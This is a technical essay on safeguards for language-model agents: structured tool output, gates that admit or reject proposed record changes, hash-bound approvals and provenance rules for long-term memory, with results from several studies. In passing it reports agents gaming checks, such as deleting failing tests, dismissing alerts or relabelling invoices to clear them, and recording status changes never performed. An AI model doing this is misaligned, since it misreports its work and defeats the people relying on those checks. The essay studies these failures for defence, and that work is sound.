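Fixed fields are better than a sentence for reporting how many rows matched and how many were returned, because the runtime can read the fields without a language model. If a search returns 20 of 143 matching rows, the runtime can fetch the other seven pages or block a reply that gives 20 as the full count. It can also insert the total of 143 into the reply by reference. If counting every match would be too slow, the tool can request 21 rows and show 20. If a twenty-first row comes back, the list shown is incomplete.

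Identifiers need a prefix that shows their type, and tools need to check it. A tool that expects a scan number should reject `doc:1064` because of its prefix. Checking only that the number exists as a scan number would have missed almost every mix-up in the archive.

Developers can test the formatter without calling a model. They can fill a test ledger with 143 overdue invoices, run the query with a limit of 20, and check that the output contains both numbers. They should also test exactly 20 matches, no matches, and a search that reaches its limit before the end of a document. A simple program can check for the required disclosures, though it catches only the omissions its developer thought of. Jeffries ran one on the 80 texts in the experiment, and it flagged all 40 misleading versions and none of the clear ones.

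To look for other defects, Jeffries asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to compare the text each formatter produces with what the code does. In an old version of the archive's software, both agents found the two defects present at the time, and together they reported twelve more. Jeffries already knew the archive's defects when writing the prompt, so a defect found in unrelated software is better evidence. Running the prompt on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, revealed a tool that reported a message as not found when the message was older than the history the tool had searched. A maintainer has accepted the fix.

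### A second source for high stakes

A decision with serious consequences needs a second source, because better formatting can't correct wrong data. Tao and Yin tested how much a second attempt depends on the data it receives. They gave an agent false tool results on 24 tasks, then had it either start again or review its first answer, twice per task. When the second attempt had clean data, starting again gave the right answer 48 times out of 48, and reviewing did so 47 times. When the data was still false, each method scored 0 out of 48.

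In a larger test with 118 tasks, only the first affected tool result was false. A single attempt succeeded 89% of the time. Doing the task twice and keeping the second answer raised this to 100%, while asking the second attempt to check the first answer gave 90%. Access to good data mattered more than an instruction to be careful. Repeating the task roughly doubled the average time, from 17 to 36 seconds.

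Running the invoice query again would return the same 20 rows. A receivables report from a separate program would show a total of 131,560 euros, which would reveal that invoices are missing. But if that program reads the same ledger, it will repeat the false "chased" status. The second source has to be independent of whatever might be wrong. To check whether anyone chased the invoices, the runtime needs the mail server's log, which contains no reminders.

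## Separating what the model proposes from what the system stores

The mail server's log can show that nobody followed up on the 20 invoices, but by then the wrong status is already in the ledger, because the runtime carried out the update as soon as the model requested it. A stricter design treats the model's request as a proposal, which has no effect by itself. Fixed code checks the proposal against a set of rules and the current records, then admits or rejects it. Only admitted proposals change committed state. The model may make as many mistakes as before, but the code rejects any that break a rule, so they don't become false records.

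### What databases already do

Databases have protected records in similar ways for decades. A transaction groups several changes so that either all take effect or none does. If a program records an invoice payment in one transaction, lowering the amount owed and raising the bank balance, a crash between the two steps can't leave the ledger with only one change. Databases also enforce integrity constraints, such as a rule that every payment must refer to an existing invoice. For work that takes hours or involves several systems, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas in 1987. A saga is a series of smaller transactions, each with a compensating action that undoes its effect, such as a refund for a payment.

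These mechanisms assume that whoever wrote the request had a good reason for it. An ordinary accounting program sets an invoice to "chased" only after it has sent the reminder, so the database doesn't need to check that the reminder went out. A language model can request the same update without having sent anything, and the database will accept it because the invoice exists and "chased" is a permitted status.

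The rules therefore have to cover what the program's structure used to guarantee. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) lists nine hazards of model-generated changes and assesses which of them a conventional database would stop. Such a database would catch duplicate records and references to missing records without extra work, and would partly catch duplicated outside effects, such as charging a card twice. It would catch three more hazards only if developers wrote the rules themselves, and it would miss the remaining three, which include changes based on outdated facts. This assessment is based on how such databases are designed, not on measurement.

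### How Mnemosyne admits a proposal

Mnemosyne is a runtime that puts a gate between proposals and committed state. Each proposal states the intended change, its assumptions and the evidence for it. A proposal for one of the 20 invoices, with a made-up number, might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Record | Invoice 2041 |
| Operation | Change status from "overdue" to "chased" |
| Assumed facts | The invoice is unpaid |
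| Evidence | None |
| Conflict scope | Status of invoice 2041 |
| Request key | `chase-2041-october` |

The conflict scope is the part of the data that two proposals can't both change without a further check. The request key identifies the request, so a retry after a crash doesn't apply the same change twice. The gate then takes five steps.

1. It parses the proposal and checks its key and conflict scope.
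2. It reads the current state and the stored evidence, ignoring rejected and unfinished proposals.
3. It applies the rules, which Chang and Geng call the constraint set. These cover whether the record may change in this way, whether the assumed facts still hold, and whether the records it depends on are still valid. If the proposal is a repair, the gate also checks what happens to the evidence that triggered it.
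4. It puts proposals with overlapping conflict scopes in order, or rejects those that clash.
5. It adds the change to a log and updates the current state in a single transaction. If it rejects the proposal, it stores the reason.

Nobody can edit or delete entries in the log, only add new ones. Mnemosyne calculates the current state from the log by leaving out entries that later ones have reversed or replaced. When a status is corrected, the old one disappears from the current state but stays in the log, where an auditor can find it. The gate reads only the current state, so it won't approve a change based on an entry that a later one has reversed.

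Emails and payments are harder to undo than ledger entries, so Mnemosyne writes them to an outbox in the same transaction as the admitted change and sends them only after the transaction commits. The result comes back as a new observation, which must also pass the gate before it counts as true.

In a correct run for invoice 2041, the assistant would first propose sending a reminder. The gate would confirm that the invoice is unpaid and that no other reminder is waiting, and the runtime would send the email and store a receipt. The assistant would then propose the status "chased" and cite the receipt. Chang and Geng didn't test failed sends or late confirmations, so their results don't cover this part of the design.

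### Rejecting "chased" without a reminder

The company can require that every change of an invoice's status to "chased" cite a receipt for a successful reminder about that invoice, sent after the due date. The proposal in the table cites nothing, so the gate rejects it at the third step. The invoice stays "overdue", and next week's search for invoices that need a reminder will still find it. The runtime can also return the reason for the rejection to the model, which may then propose sending the reminder.

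As with ToolGate, the gate protects only the stored records, so the runtime still has to check the reply separately.

Chang and Geng work through similar cases for a travel booking. In one, an agent proposes to book a hotel, assuming that the customer's flight is confirmed. The proposal has every required field, but the gate rejects the proposal because the airline has cancelled the flight. In another, an agent tries to charge the same deposit again under a new payment key. The gate rejects the charge because the rule applies to the deposit owed, regardless of the key the agent made up for the payment company.

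### The authority-separation theorem

Chang and Geng prove that the quality of the model has no effect on whether committed records satisfy the constraints. Their result, which they call the authority-separation theorem, assumes that the model can only propose changes, that the log can grow only through the gate, and that the gate admits only changes that satisfy the constraints.

The proof is by induction on the length of the log. At the start, the log is empty or contains only trusted records. Suppose every entry satisfies C after k changes. The next entry must have come through the gate, which admits only changes that satisfy C, so every entry still satisfies C after k + 1 changes, and therefore after any number of changes. This holds whether or not the model is accurate or honest, so a better model makes more useful proposals but doesn't affect whether the records satisfy C.

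Chang and Geng acknowledge that this proof is deliberately simple. The difficulty lies in satisfying its two assumptions, that nothing can bypass the gate and that the constraint set captures what the company needs.

The first condition requires ordinary access control. The theorem no longer applies if the assistant's ledger tool or a nightly import can write directly to the database. The company should give the gate the only account that can change the ledger and give the assistant's tools read-only access. Mnemosyne's developers tested for several ways around the gate, but they don't claim a machine-checked proof that none exists. A learning system must also be unable to relax the rules on its own. Chang and Geng allow changes to the constraint set only through a separate, explicitly approved step.

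The proof also assumes that the ledger satisfies the rules at the start. A company that installs the gate today already has a ledger, which in this case marks 20 invoices as chased without a receipt. The gate will treat those entries as facts. If a rule prevents a second reminder within 30 days, the gate will even block the reminders that should have gone out. The company has to check its old records against the new rules before it can rely on the theorem.

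### Why the rules are the hard part

Chang and Geng argue that most of the rules that guard against mistakes don't need custom code. Some follow from information the application already has, such as the list of permitted status changes. Others are short declarations, for instance that a certain change needs a certain kind of evidence. Only rules specific to the business, such as a capacity limit, need their own code. Chang and Geng say these were a small minority in Mnemosyne but give no counts. Somebody also still has to think of each declaration before it can be written.

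Even a sensible set of rules will admit some false records. Suppose a customer answers the reminder with "We can't pay before 30 October." The assistant proposes to record a promise to pay on 30 October and cites the email. The rules require an unpaid invoice, a date within the next 60 days and an email from that customer. The proposal meets all three requirements, so the gate admits it. The customer made no such promise, but the ledger now contains one, and the company may hold back further reminders because of it.

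Inserting the date by reference wouldn't help, because the date is correct. A verifier could compare the proposed entry with the email, and the gate could block entries that fail this check. The gate's code would still be fixed, but the decision would now depend on a model that sometimes passes unsupported claims. A simpler measure is to store the customer's sentence next to the promised date, so the person planning next week's calls can see what the customer wrote.

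Chang and Geng acknowledge that their guarantee covers consistency with the rules and admitted observations, but not whether those observations match the outside world. For example, a receipt for a reminder would satisfy the "chased" rule even if the reminder went to an old address and never reached the customer.

### Repairs that hide the problem

A model asked to fix a problem may remove the signs of it instead. In an example from Chang and Geng, a coding agent finds that a program fails its tests and proposes deleting them. The next automatic run succeeds, so anyone who looks only at that result will think the agent fixed the fault.

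The same could happen with the ledger. Suppose a nightly check raises an alert because 20 invoices are marked as chased without a receipt, and somebody asks the assistant to deal with it. The quickest response would be to dismiss the alert. Mnemosyne rejects such a repair unless a rule confirms that the underlying problem is gone, or the evidence that triggered the repair stays in force and anyone can still look it up. If neither is certain, the gate should reject the proposal or pass it to a person.

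A useless repair can meet the second condition, but it leaves the alert open for someone else to see. The first condition depends on how well the company has defined "gone". If the rule only requires that no invoice is "chased" without a receipt, the assistant could mark all 20 invoices "disputed" and clear the alert. To prevent this, the company would need another rule that an invoice can be "disputed" only if the customer has sent a message.

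A reversal can also affect records that depend on the one it changes. If the company charges late fees only after a reminder, resetting invoice 2041 to "overdue" would leave any late fee on it without a basis. Mnemosyne rejects a reversal that would leave another valid record without a basis, so the assistant would have to propose cancelling the fee too.

### Nine benchmarks and a comparison with Temporal

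Chang and Geng tested Mnemosyne on nine benchmarks, each built around a kind of change that the gate should stop. They compared it with versions that lacked the relevant protection. Mnemosyne had no violations on any of them. The table shows the violations in the least protected version and how many valid operations Mnemosyne still admitted.

| What the benchmark tests | Violations committed without the gate | Valid operations admitted by Mnemosyne |
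|---|---|---|
| Proposers that write directly to the log | 35 | 5 |
| Simultaneous proposals for a limited resource | 48 | 32 |
| Repairs that hide their own trigger | 20 | 8 |
| Stored obligations that change records when they fall due | 16 | 4 |
| Reversed records that still count as current | 7 | 2 |
| Duplicate or malformed writes to storage | 64 | 64 |
| Complete planning and recovery tasks | 3 | 6 |
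| Proposers of different quality | 37 | 23 |
| Errors that ordinary workflow checks miss | 6 | 4 |

A correct gate must score zero violations on these benchmarks, because a violation is defined as something the gate's rules forbid. Chang and Geng read the results as evidence that the code works and that nothing bypassed the gate in these tests. The benchmarks provide little evidence of how many false records would get past the rules in a real company.

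The benchmark illustrates the theorem with six simulated proposers of different quality, each of which made ten proposals. The gate admitted eight proposals from the one that imitated a planning program, six from the one that imitated a language model, and one from an adversarial proposer. No proposer got an invalid change into the log.

Chang and Geng also ran four cases on Temporal, a widely used product that keeps long-running tasks going through crashes and retries. One was valid. The other three were a plan based on outdated facts, a repair that destroyed evidence and a reversal that left another record without a basis. With ordinary checks on format, permitted status changes and duplicates, Temporal committed all four. With Mnemosyne's gate added, it committed only the valid one. Chang and Geng chose the three faults because the ordinary checks don't cover them, and they note that a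 developer could write the missing checks for Temporal by hand.

### Eighty proposals from real models

The nine benchmarks used scripted proposers, so Chang and Geng added two small trials with real models. They used Claude, GPT and two settings of DeepSeek, which they count as four models. Each made ten proposals for scheduling jobs on a set of machines before work began, and ten more after something went wrong partway through. None of the 80 proposals led to an invalid commit.

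Of the 40 proposals made partway through, the gate admitted 24 and rejected 16, recording four of the rejections as explicit safety rejections. In one of these four, DeepSeek proposed a repair that touched two steps when the limit was one. Chang and Geng conclude that 40% of the repair proposals were inadmissible, but this is probably too harsh on the models, because a model could also respond by refusing a request. In one episode, Claude refused an unsafe request to undo finished work, and the trial's records list this as a rejection by the model.

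The design should prevent invalid commits, so their absence is again expected. A separate program did the scoring, but it came from Chang and Geng's own benchmark project and read the gate's records without checking the schedules against outside facts. It is more informative that the gate admitted 60% of the mid-task proposals, because this means it didn't avoid invalid commits by rejecting everything. Two small trials on one kind of task can't show how often the gate would block good proposals elsewhere.

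In a test on a local SQLite database, the gate slowed processing only slightly. Compared with writing the same changes unchecked, it reduced the number of operations processed per second by 6.6%, 5.2% and 6.5% in runs of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 operations. Growth of the log slowed processing far more. Even without the checks, the rate fell from 3,179 operations per second in the 1,000-operation run to 1,079 in the 5,000-operation run. The test applied only quick rules about permitted changes and current state. A rule that had to fetch a receipt from another system would take longer.

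### Rules derived from an ontology

Mnemosyne leaves each company to work out its own constraint set. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) offers a procedure for doing so. A human expert first writes an ontology, a structured description of the things in a field of work, the processes they go through and the roles people play. A language model then derives invariants from the written policies and from the conditions that must hold before each process can take place. Invariants are statements that must always be true of the records.

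For the invoices, the expert would describe processes such as sending a reminder, charging a late fee and recording a payment. Asking what must be true before a fee is due would lead to the 30 days, the reminder and the absence of a dispute. Sterling suggests that the expert then follow an invoice through its whole life and add an invariant for any change that should be impossible but that nothing yet prevents. This is more systematic than waiting for mistakes, but it will still miss any condition the expert doesn't think of.

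In Sterling's architecture, Agentic Redux, each agent sees only the part of the records it needs and can only propose changes. A "meta-agent", which is a fixed checklist and not a language model, computes what the records would look like after the change and tests every invariant on the result. It commits the change if all of them hold. Otherwise, the first invariant that fails determines whether it rejects the proposal or passes it to a person. Every decision adds exactly one entry to a permanent log. Like Chang and Geng, Sterling proves by induction that if the starting records satisfy all the invariants, every later version does too.

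The design came from Sterling's work on billing for drug tests in Arizona. In one example, a patient called David has gone more than 90 days without a positive result, which entitles him to three detailed tests in 90 days. He takes one on 23 March. On 26 March a cheaper test detects opioids, and his clinic orders another detailed test to confirm the result. But the positive result has cut his entitlement to one detailed test every seven days, so the insurer won't pay for this one. A billing agent still using his old entitlement would approve the claim. The checklist has access to both clinical and billing records, so it can stop the claim.

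### Checking a change or the state it leads to

The two designs differ in how they handle proposals that conflict only when combined. Sterling gives the example of two agents that propose to spend 45,000 and 60,000 dollars from a budget of 100,000. Mnemosyne detects the conflict if both proposals declare the budget as their conflict scope, and Chang and Geng exclude undeclared conflicts from their guarantee. Sterling's checklist needs no such declaration because it is applied to the second proposal after the first has taken effect, when the total would be 105,000. This requires every decision to go through a single queue, while Mnemosyne can process unrelated changes at the same time.

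Testing the result also catches mistakes in the code that applies a change. If a bug marks the wrong invoice as chased, the result breaks the invariant even though the proposal was fine. But under Sterling's definitions, the checklist tests only the resulting records, so it rejects any change that leaves a "chased" invoice without a receipt in the ledger, even if the error was already there. It would reject a payment on an unrelated invoice, and even a correction to one of the 20, because the other 19 errors would remain. The company would have to correct all 20 in one change or have a person override the rule.

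Sterling allows such overrides. The supervisor, called a counselor, may commit a change that breaks an invariant but has to record the decision in the same log. In the formal version, all other work stops until the counselor decides, so the records can't change in the meantime. The guarantee then holds only if the counselor's changes also respect the invariants.

As with other formal rules, the proofs can't catch a late-fee period that the expert or the model got wrong, so a person who knows the contracts should read the final list of invariants. Sterling provides working code for drug-test billing and for reporting security flaws to software makers, but no measured error rates or costs. A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, and although Sterling corrected errors in earlier versions, an independent check would still be worthwhile.

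### Tying an approval to one version

Some changes need a person's judgment, such as charging an important customer a late fee. A manager may approve a letter charging the fee, and the assistant may then reword it or update the amount before it goes out. If the runtime stores only that the letter was approved, it will send a version the manager never saw.

The approval includes a hash of the letter's exact text, the same kind of code that a receipt contains. Just before sending the letter, the runtime recalculates the hash and stops the letter if the two differ, so that text changed after approval is not sent.

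Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, examine this mechanism in Lightcap, an application that publishes answers written by a language model. Each approval covers the exact answer, the user's request and a "contract" that sets out what the answer must do. They prove that using an approval for a different text would require finding two texts with the same hash, which is practically impossible with current methods.

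Lightcap's checker is itself a language model, and it was bad at detecting unsupported content. Human reviewers had marked unsupported content in 302 of 900 test answers, and the checker, using a 14-billion-parameter model, approved 291 of the 302. With a simpler prompt that asked only whether the evidence supported every statement, the same model approved 41 of them, but it also approved just 67% of the supported answers, compared with 95% under Lightcap's original prompt. The hash ensures that the application publishes what the checker approved, so any unsupported content the checker misses is published too.

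### What to do when the draft changes

An application also needs a policy for drafts that change after approval. Alpay and Alpay compared five policies on 100 questions about passages of text. A small model wrote the answers, and the checker approved 65. A larger model's revisions then changed 28 of the 65. An answer counted as wrong if it didn't exactly match one written by a person.

| Policy | Answers published | Wrong answers among them |
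|---|---|---|
| Publish the revision under the old approval | 65 | 24 |
| Publish only if nothing changed | 37 | 2 |
| Publish the version that was approved | 65 | 12 |
| Check the revision again and withhold it if it fails | 53 | 14 |
| Check it again and fall back on the approved version | 65 | 18 |

Letting the old approval cover the revision gave the most wrong answers. Returning to the approved version halved that number and still published everything. Checking the revision again did worse than returning to the approved version, because the checker accepted nine revisions that made a right answer wrong and only three that made a wrong answer right. The sample is small, so this difference could be due to chance. Some answers were also counted as wrong only because they were worded differently, such as "4.7 yards per carry" where the expected answer was "4.7".

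The safest policy was to publish only answers that the revision had not changed. Few of those answers were wrong, probably because two models had in effect agreed on them. For a late-fee letter, where a delay does little harm, the runtime could hold back any changed draft and ask the manager again.

### When the facts change instead

A letter can also become wrong while its text stays the same. Suppose the manager approves a late fee at 9:00, the customer's payment arrives at 10:00 and the letter goes out at 11:00. The letter's hash still matches, even though its contents are out of date.

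Alpay and Alpay tested this by changing the recorded version of the evidence behind the 65 approved answers. Lightcap's publication check accepted all 65, because the approval didn't include the evidence version. The check had correctly rejected every case where the answer, request or contract had changed. Lightcap did compare evidence versions when restoring an earlier answer, and it rejected all 65 at that step. Adding the same comparison to the publication check fixed the problem.

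Approval of the late-fee letter should therefore cover the versions of the invoice and the contract as well as the letter's text. Immediately before the gate puts the letter in the outbox, it should check that none of the three has changed since approval. If the customer has paid in the meantime, the invoice has a new version and the letter needs a new approval.

### Approvals given by people

*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes how human approvers can maintain this separation when agents draft rules about sharing data. Each approval covers the hash of one exact draft, works only once and expires soon. A service that no agent can contact issues the approval and logs who gave it. The approver sees what changed from the version now in force, which makes an altered figure easier to spot than in a full document.

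The approval proves which text the person accepted, but they may have accepted it without reading it. Rhodes and Kang (2026) make a similar point in *Beyond the Document* about signed reports, where a signature records what somebody issued but doesn't make its statements true. *Subjects, Not Authors* warns that approval becomes a formality when too many drafts arrive. It proposes that two people review any change flagged as sensitive, and that each person handle only a limited number of flagged changes in a given period. The rest would wait in a queue whose length is public, so everyone can see when reviewers are falling behind.

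A manager who spent one minute on each letter for the 143 overdue invoices would need almost two and a half hours, and few people would read the last letter as carefully as the first. If the company uses a fixed letter, the manager can approve its wording once. The manager then only has to check a list of customers, amounts and dates, and the runtime can compare most of that with the ledger first.

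## Keeping unverified text out of long-term memory

A gate can protect the ledger, but the assistant also has a long-term memory. This is text that the runtime saves in one session and adds to the model's input in later ones, such as facts about customers, summaries of conversations and past answers. The model wrote most of this text, so it can be false in all the ways an answer can. In later sessions it appears in the input beside contracts and tool results, and the model tends to treat it as evidence.

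Suppose an invoice tool returns only its first 20 rows, and on 7 October the assistant saves "20 invoices overdue" to memory. On 7 November somebody asks whether the backlog is shrinking. The runtime retrieves the note and the tool returns 20 rows, so the assistant reports that the number has held steady, and saves that too. By December it has two notes and a tool result that all give 20 because of the same row limit. Fixing the tool doesn't remove the notes. If the repaired tool correctly returns 150 matches in November instead, the assistant may compare this with its October note and report that overdue invoices have risen more than sevenfold in a month.

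*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation, in which a stored error affects later work, from reproduction, in which that work is stored as a new entry with the same error. *Honest Lying* (2026) describes this loop in agents that write themselves lessons after failed attempts. The agents stored false diagnoses, acted on them despite contrary evidence and reinforced them in later notes. Stored notes can also become faulty when the material behind them is good. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents repeatedly condensed their experience of tasks into notes, and some ended up doing worse than they did with no memory.

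### Errors at each stage

A memory system extracts facts from a conversation, updates outdated entries and stores the result. When a later question arrives, it retrieves matching entries and passes them to the model, which answers. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested six such systems on invented conversations with 20 simulated users, followed by 3,467 questions. GPT-4o graded the results. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates on the shorter version of the test. The extraction rates cover five systems, because the sixth doesn't expose what it extracts.

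| Stage | Error | Range across systems |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Misses a fact it should save | 26–85% |
| Extract | Saves a false remark by the assistant that the user never confirmed | 19–55% |
| Update | Misses a change | 37–94% |
| Update | Records a change wrongly | 0.3–1.2% |
| Retrieve and answer | Gives a wrong answer | 15–30% |
| Retrieve and answer | Gives no answer because the memory is missing | 18–35% |

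The second row measures how often a system saves the assistant's own words as facts. Memobase saved the fewest false remarks but missed the most facts, and MemOS did the reverse. The low rate of wrongly recorded changes is less reassuring than it looks because, as Chen and colleagues point out, few changes reach the update stage, since the system often never saved the original fact. MemOS gave the most correct answers, but its developer, MemTensor, employs several of the researchers.

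*HaluMem* has no separate score for retrieval. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tested models on questions where an old memory conflicted with factual evidence. With the memory system Mem0, 70% of answers were correct when it retrieved only the evidence, compared with 36% when it also retrieved the conflicting memory. Asking the model "Are you sure?" increased the influence of misleading memories.

Extraction can also make a remark sound more certain than it was. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave Mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, a tentative remark about a colleague's promotion. Both rewrote it as a definite fact in every test, while a store that kept the original wording never did. In another test, the promotion was real but was later revoked in a session the memory never received. Nothing in the entry showed how old it was, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted the colleague access she was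 no longer entitled to on 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

### Separate stores for observations and generated text

The runtime can keep observations, such as tool results, emails and users' own words, in one store and never rewrite them. Notes, summaries and past answers go in a second store. For a factual question, the runtime retrieves observations or queries the live source, and uses the second store only to decide where to look.

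Keeping the original text also improves answers. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked a DeepSeek model 500 questions about long chat histories. The model scored 39% with a short set of notes, 41% with passages retrieved from the original conversations, and 60% with both.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that records each memory entry's origin, what it depends on, what role it may play as evidence and whether it is still valid. A program then determines whether the assistant may state the entry as fact. In 24 hand-written cases, it blocked or qualified all 19 unsafe statements and kept all five supported ones. The cases were few and written by the designers, so the results show only that the rules work as intended.

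### A source and an expiry date

Every memory entry needs a recorded source and an expiry date. An entry such as "20 invoices overdue" should expire the same day, because any payment can change the count, while a customer's preferred language might stay current for years. Once an entry has expired, the runtime should repeat the query instead of retrieving the old result.

The runtime has to enforce these fields, because models respond unreliably to labels. Kwon gave five models the same false statement about access rights in different wordings. With definite wording, nearly every combination of model and stated source wrongly granted 81% of requests, including when the text named no source. Marking an entry "unverified" helped some models and had no effect on others. When told not to trust the memory, the models referred every decision to a person, even when the memory was right. When Kwon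 added a reliable directory to check, the three models tested made the correct decision every time. For overdue invoices, the ledger serves as the reliable source.

### Promotion after a check

Some notes are worth trusting later, such as a conclusion that took an hour of work to reach. The runtime can treat each note as a proposal and promote it to trusted memory only after checking it. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) sets strict conditions for promotion. The evidence must support the note and be independent or explicitly verified, the note's scope must be clear, no strong counterexample may be visible, and the note must not mislead a future agent. These conditions would exclude, for example, claims that a software fix worked when nobody had independently confirmed the outcome.

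A model shouldn't check its own notes. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), models graded their own answers as they saved them. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%.

A separate verifier also misses many unsupported notes. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, tested three models on 391 notes that memory systems had written from long conversations. The earlier conversation did not support 78 of the notes, and the verifiers accepted between 59% and 90% of those, depending on the model and the method. According to one unsupported note, a user "is actively building" a sports academy and her friends support the project. In the conversation, she had only said she hoped to establish one, and her friends were supportive in general. Each part of the note resembles something in the conversation,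 which makes the false combination hard to spot.

Verifiers need more than the passages a note cites, because the writer often leaves out some that support it. With only the cited passages, Gemma rejected 42% of the valid notes that were partly supported by uncited ones. When Liu and Zhao added other passages from the earlier conversation, Gemma rejected fewer than 5% of those notes. But more evidence didn't reliably help verifiers catch false notes, and asking them to check more details could make them reject valid ones. When Liu and Zhao asked the verifiers to confirm four additional true details, Gemma's acceptance of valid notes fell from 93% to 3% and Llama's from 97% to 36%, while Qwen's hardly changed.

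The runtime can instead check a count or total in a note against the fields in the tool's output, as it would for a reply.

### Counting copies once

The October and November notes shouldn't count as two confirmations, because both come from the same truncated search. A rule can group entries by their original source and count each group once. The runtime should do this counting, not the model. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports that telling a model about repeated sources can also weaken its use of independent evidence.

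*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on teams of six agents that shared a memory. A model then answered questions using only that memory. When the memory held a false entry and nothing that contradicted it, the model repeated the false entry 97% to 99% of the time.

One rule merged near-identical evidence and then required two independent sources. Depending on the model, it admitted 12% to 31% of false claims but only 5% to 13% of true ones. Many true claims have only one good source. The invoice total, for example, appears only in the ledger. It is sensible to count copies as a single source without requiring two sources for every claim.

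A different rule admitted recent claims from an authoritative type of source if nothing contradicted them. It admitted 12% to 16% of false claims and 13% to 48% of true ones, and the model gave the false answer to only 6% to 9% of questions. The rule depends on the source label, so it can admit a false claim labelled as authoritative.

### Withdrawing entries that depend on an error

If each memory entry records which other entries the model used to write it, the runtime can trace everything based on a false entry. If "20 invoices overdue" were withdrawn, the runtime would flag the November note, any monthly summary that quotes it and any staffing plan based on that summary. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines this tracing with a holding area for new entries, and blocks irreversible tool calls that depend on entries still held there.

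The links between sources and the entries derived from them have to be nearly complete, because one missing link can hide a whole chain of later entries. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) withdraws everything derived from a changed source and restores only what passes a new check. With 1% of the links removed, its leak rate, which measures outdated content that escapes withdrawal, was 17.7%.

In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) compared ways of handling a change in 13 patients' medication records. He replaced one order per patient with a version at twice the strength, then asked two small models for a medication list.

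| After the change | Lists with the new strength, first model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave dependent entries as they are | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Withdraw them without replacement | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Withdraw and rewrite them | 9 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Rewrite the whole memory | 8 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Read the current records with no memory | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

When the entries were left unchanged, each model put the old strength on 8 of its 13 lists. Withdrawing the entries removed the drug from the list, which is safer only if someone notices that it's missing. When rewriting the entries failed, the model left out the new strength even though it was in the input. The models that read the records directly omitted other drugs more often, so their lists weren't significantly better overall.

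Rewriting only the affected memory entries took 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than rewriting all of them. But when the records were short, building, updating and using the memory took 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading the records. With about 10,000 tokens of records, the memory took fewer tokens overall than rereading everything once it had been used 2 to 14 times. Rereading only the relevant documents took the fewest tokens at every length Chu tested.

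### Checking an update and everything it depends on

An update can be consistent with the rest of memory and still add an error. Suppose memory contains the false count of 20 and a correct plan to assign two people to reminders. The assistant proposes keeping the count and assigning only one person. If the runtime checks only whether the plan fits the count, it will accept the change, and the plan will then be wrong too.

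Lin and colleagues tested four rules for accepting such updates. They wrote six fictional workspaces, each with four linked projects and 13 or 14 stored items, and changed the source facts twice. After each change, a model could make up to two proposals for updating the items, and a program checked every item against exact rules. They ran each workspace twice. The table shows the results for DeepSeek Flash.

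| Rule for accepting updates | Items wrong at the end | Runs ending fully correct | Updates that broke a correct item | Item checks | Link checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 4.8% | 8 of 12 | 3 | 776 | 0 |
| Accept all changes or none | 19.0% | 8 of 12 | 0 | 790 | 0 |
| Check each item against the entries already accepted | 2.4% | 10 of 12 | 0 | 1,332 | 0 |
| Check each item and everything it depends on | 2.4% | 10 of 12 | 0 | 902 | 381 |

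The all-or-none rule protected correct items but left the most errors, because one bad item blocked every good one in the same proposal. The last two rules left equally few errors. In a separate replay of 130 DeepSeek proposals, however, checking only against accepted entries broke correct items in 5 cases, and accepting everything broke them in 13. Checking everything an item depends on broke none and improved the memory in 67 cases, compared with 48 for the all-or-none rule.

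Over the 12 runs, the last rule used only 128 more input tokens than accepting everything, which used nearly 55,000. But with so few workspaces, the improvement from 4.8% to 2.4% could be due to chance. A second model, GLM Flash, made no errors in the main test, so the checks didn't improve its results. In the replay, the last rule blocked some of GLM's correct updates and raised its share of wrong items from 1.3% to 1.8%.

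The test also supplied exact rules and a complete list of links, which a company would have to produce itself. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a model found 414 of 426 links. All 12 missing links were in one workspace, and their absence left two outdated items outside the scope of the first repair. A program that applied the exact rules directly got every item right without calling a model. A company that can write such rules for a value should compute the value instead of asking a model to maintain it.

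### How strict to be

Most notes can't be checked with an exact rule, so the company has to choose between losing valid notes and storing false ones. The table shows roughly what Liu and Zhao's most thorough check would have changed compared with saving all 391 notes.

| Verifier | Unsupported notes blocked, of 78 | Valid notes lost, of 313 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 32 | 19 |
| Qwen | 18 | 29 |
| Llama | 9 | 8 |

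With Gemma as the verifier, the check is worthwhile if a false note does at least 0.6 times as much harm as a missing valid one; with Qwen, the threshold is 1.6 times. Because the same policy can help or hurt depending on the verifier, a company should measure how many false notes the check blocks and how many valid ones it rejects on its own data before turning it on.

On questions that depended on a particular note, Liu and Zhao found that distorting the note raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing it raised the rate by 93 to nearly 100. The two errors look about equally bad in these figures, but they measured only a single answer, not what happens when the assistant saves that answer and reads it again. The model also had no way to recover the missing information. A runtime that keeps the original observations can often find the fact again after rejecting a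 note. This favours a strict rule for accepting notes about anything the assistant can look up.

A strict rule would also discard useful inferences, such as that a customer pays only after a phone call, while a loose rule would store them as fact. The runtime can keep an inference, as it can in a reply, by labeling it as an inference and linking it to the facts behind it. It should also preserve any hedges in the original wording. In Kwon's access test, adding "probably" to the false statement cut the rate of wrongly granted access from 81% to zero on two models and to between 24% and 40% on the other three. Adding "reportedly" made little difference on most models.

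For the overdue invoices, the assistant can save the ledger query instead of the number, then run the query again in November.

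## What the safeguards cost and how they combine

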